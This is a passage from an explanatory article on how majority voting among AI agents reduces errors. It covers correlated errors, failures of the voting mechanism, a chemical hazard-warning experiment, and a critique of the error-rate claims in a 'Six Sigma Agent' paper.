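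Correlation alone doesn't determine this floor, which also depends on how the errors are related. Suppose samples are wrong 5.5% of the time with a correlation of 0.12. If they are correlated because all of them sometimes share a single outcome, the floor is 0.7%. Anchan and Sen show that other kinds of dependence can put it anywhere from zero to 3.1%. The floor is zero if the model is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, because enough votes will then find the right answer.

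The difference is large over a long chain. If every step has an independent 0.7% error rate after voting, a 100-step task succeeds about half the time. At 3.1%, it succeeds about 4% of the time. Without voting, it succeeds 0.35% of the time.

The voting procedure can fail too. Tunctürk and colleagues write the failure rate of a voting system as

v + (1 − v) × Φ

where v is the probability that the voter fails and Φ is the probability that the agents outvote the right answer. However many agents vote, the system fails at least as often as its voter. In a chain, this adds up. If each of 1,000 steps has a voter that fails 0.1% of the time, the chain succeeds at most 37% of the time. MAKER largely avoids the problem because its voter is simple code that counts identical answers.

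One experiment tested majority voting on a system that reads official hazard warnings for chemicals from a web page. Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times, for 90 runs per model. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 runs and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30. The majority vote failed only once. In that run, a server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree, and one of them had omitted a warning.

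Tunctürk and colleagues used the models' separate results to estimate a failure rate of 3.6% to 6.2% for the vote, compared with 8.2% to 12.6% for Gemini alone and 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini alone. If the voter failed 5% of the time, the vote's estimated failure rate would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, removing most of its advantage over Gemini. Nine substances are too few to show how much better or worse a vote is than any one model, but the example shows that a designer should compare a vote with the best single model rather than the average one.

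Voting also can't repair an error that happened before the vote. If an earlier agent opens the page for the wrong chemical, all three models may read it perfectly and agree on the wrong warnings. Adding layers of voting can make matters worse. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) models trees of agents in which each group votes and passes its decision upward. In their model, if the agents share enough errors and lose enough information in passing messages, each layer brings the decision closer to a coin toss.

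### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Six Sigma Agent* that voting can bring AI systems to 3.4 errors per million actions, the target of the Six Sigma quality programme in manufacturing. Their system breaks a task into small actions, asks several models to do each one, and adds votes when they disagree, up to thirteen in total. They say that a 5% error rate per model is low enough for this, and that the design can tolerate an error correlation of about 0.99.

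Their own formula contradicts the claim about correlation. It is the same shared-outcome formula that Anchan and Sen use:

error after voting = ρ × p + (1 − ρ) × (error after voting if independent)

With ρ = 0.99 and p = 5%, the error rate after voting is about 4.95%, so voting barely reduces it. Patel and colleagues made an algebra mistake when they solved the formula for the highest tolerable correlation, so their expression equals 1 − ρ instead of ρ. With thirteen votes, the correct limit on ρ is about 0.00005. Their example uses eleven votes, which would miss the target even with fully independent errors, because by their own calculation a 5% error rate requires thirteen.

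They report correlations much higher than that limit: 0.42 for repeated answers from one model, 0.18 after varying the randomness of its answers, and about 0.08 for models from different families. At 0.08, their formula gives an error rate of 0.4%, or 4,000 per million actions. That is 2.5 times lower than the 1% they give for a single GPT-4o, but they claim a 2,900-fold improvement. The 0.4% estimate also depends on the shared-outcome assumption. Under Anchan and Sen's more general formula, the floor could be anywhere from zero to 1.8%.

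The reported 3.4 errors per million don't settle the question either. An appendix explains that the error rates are calculated from the binomial formula, which assumes independent errors, rather than counted from the system's mistakes. For thirteen votes, the formula gives about one error per million, not 3.4. Patel and colleagues would need almost 900,000 actions in a row without an error to show by counting that the rate is below 3.4 per million.

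They also write that voting can't correct errors that all the agents share. This matters most for long tasks. At 3.4 errors per million actions, a chain of 294,000 actions would have about a 37% chance of success, not the 99.9% they give. The chance would be 99.9% for a chain of about 294 actions. At the 0.4% error rate implied by their correlation figure, a chain of 173 actions would fail half the time.
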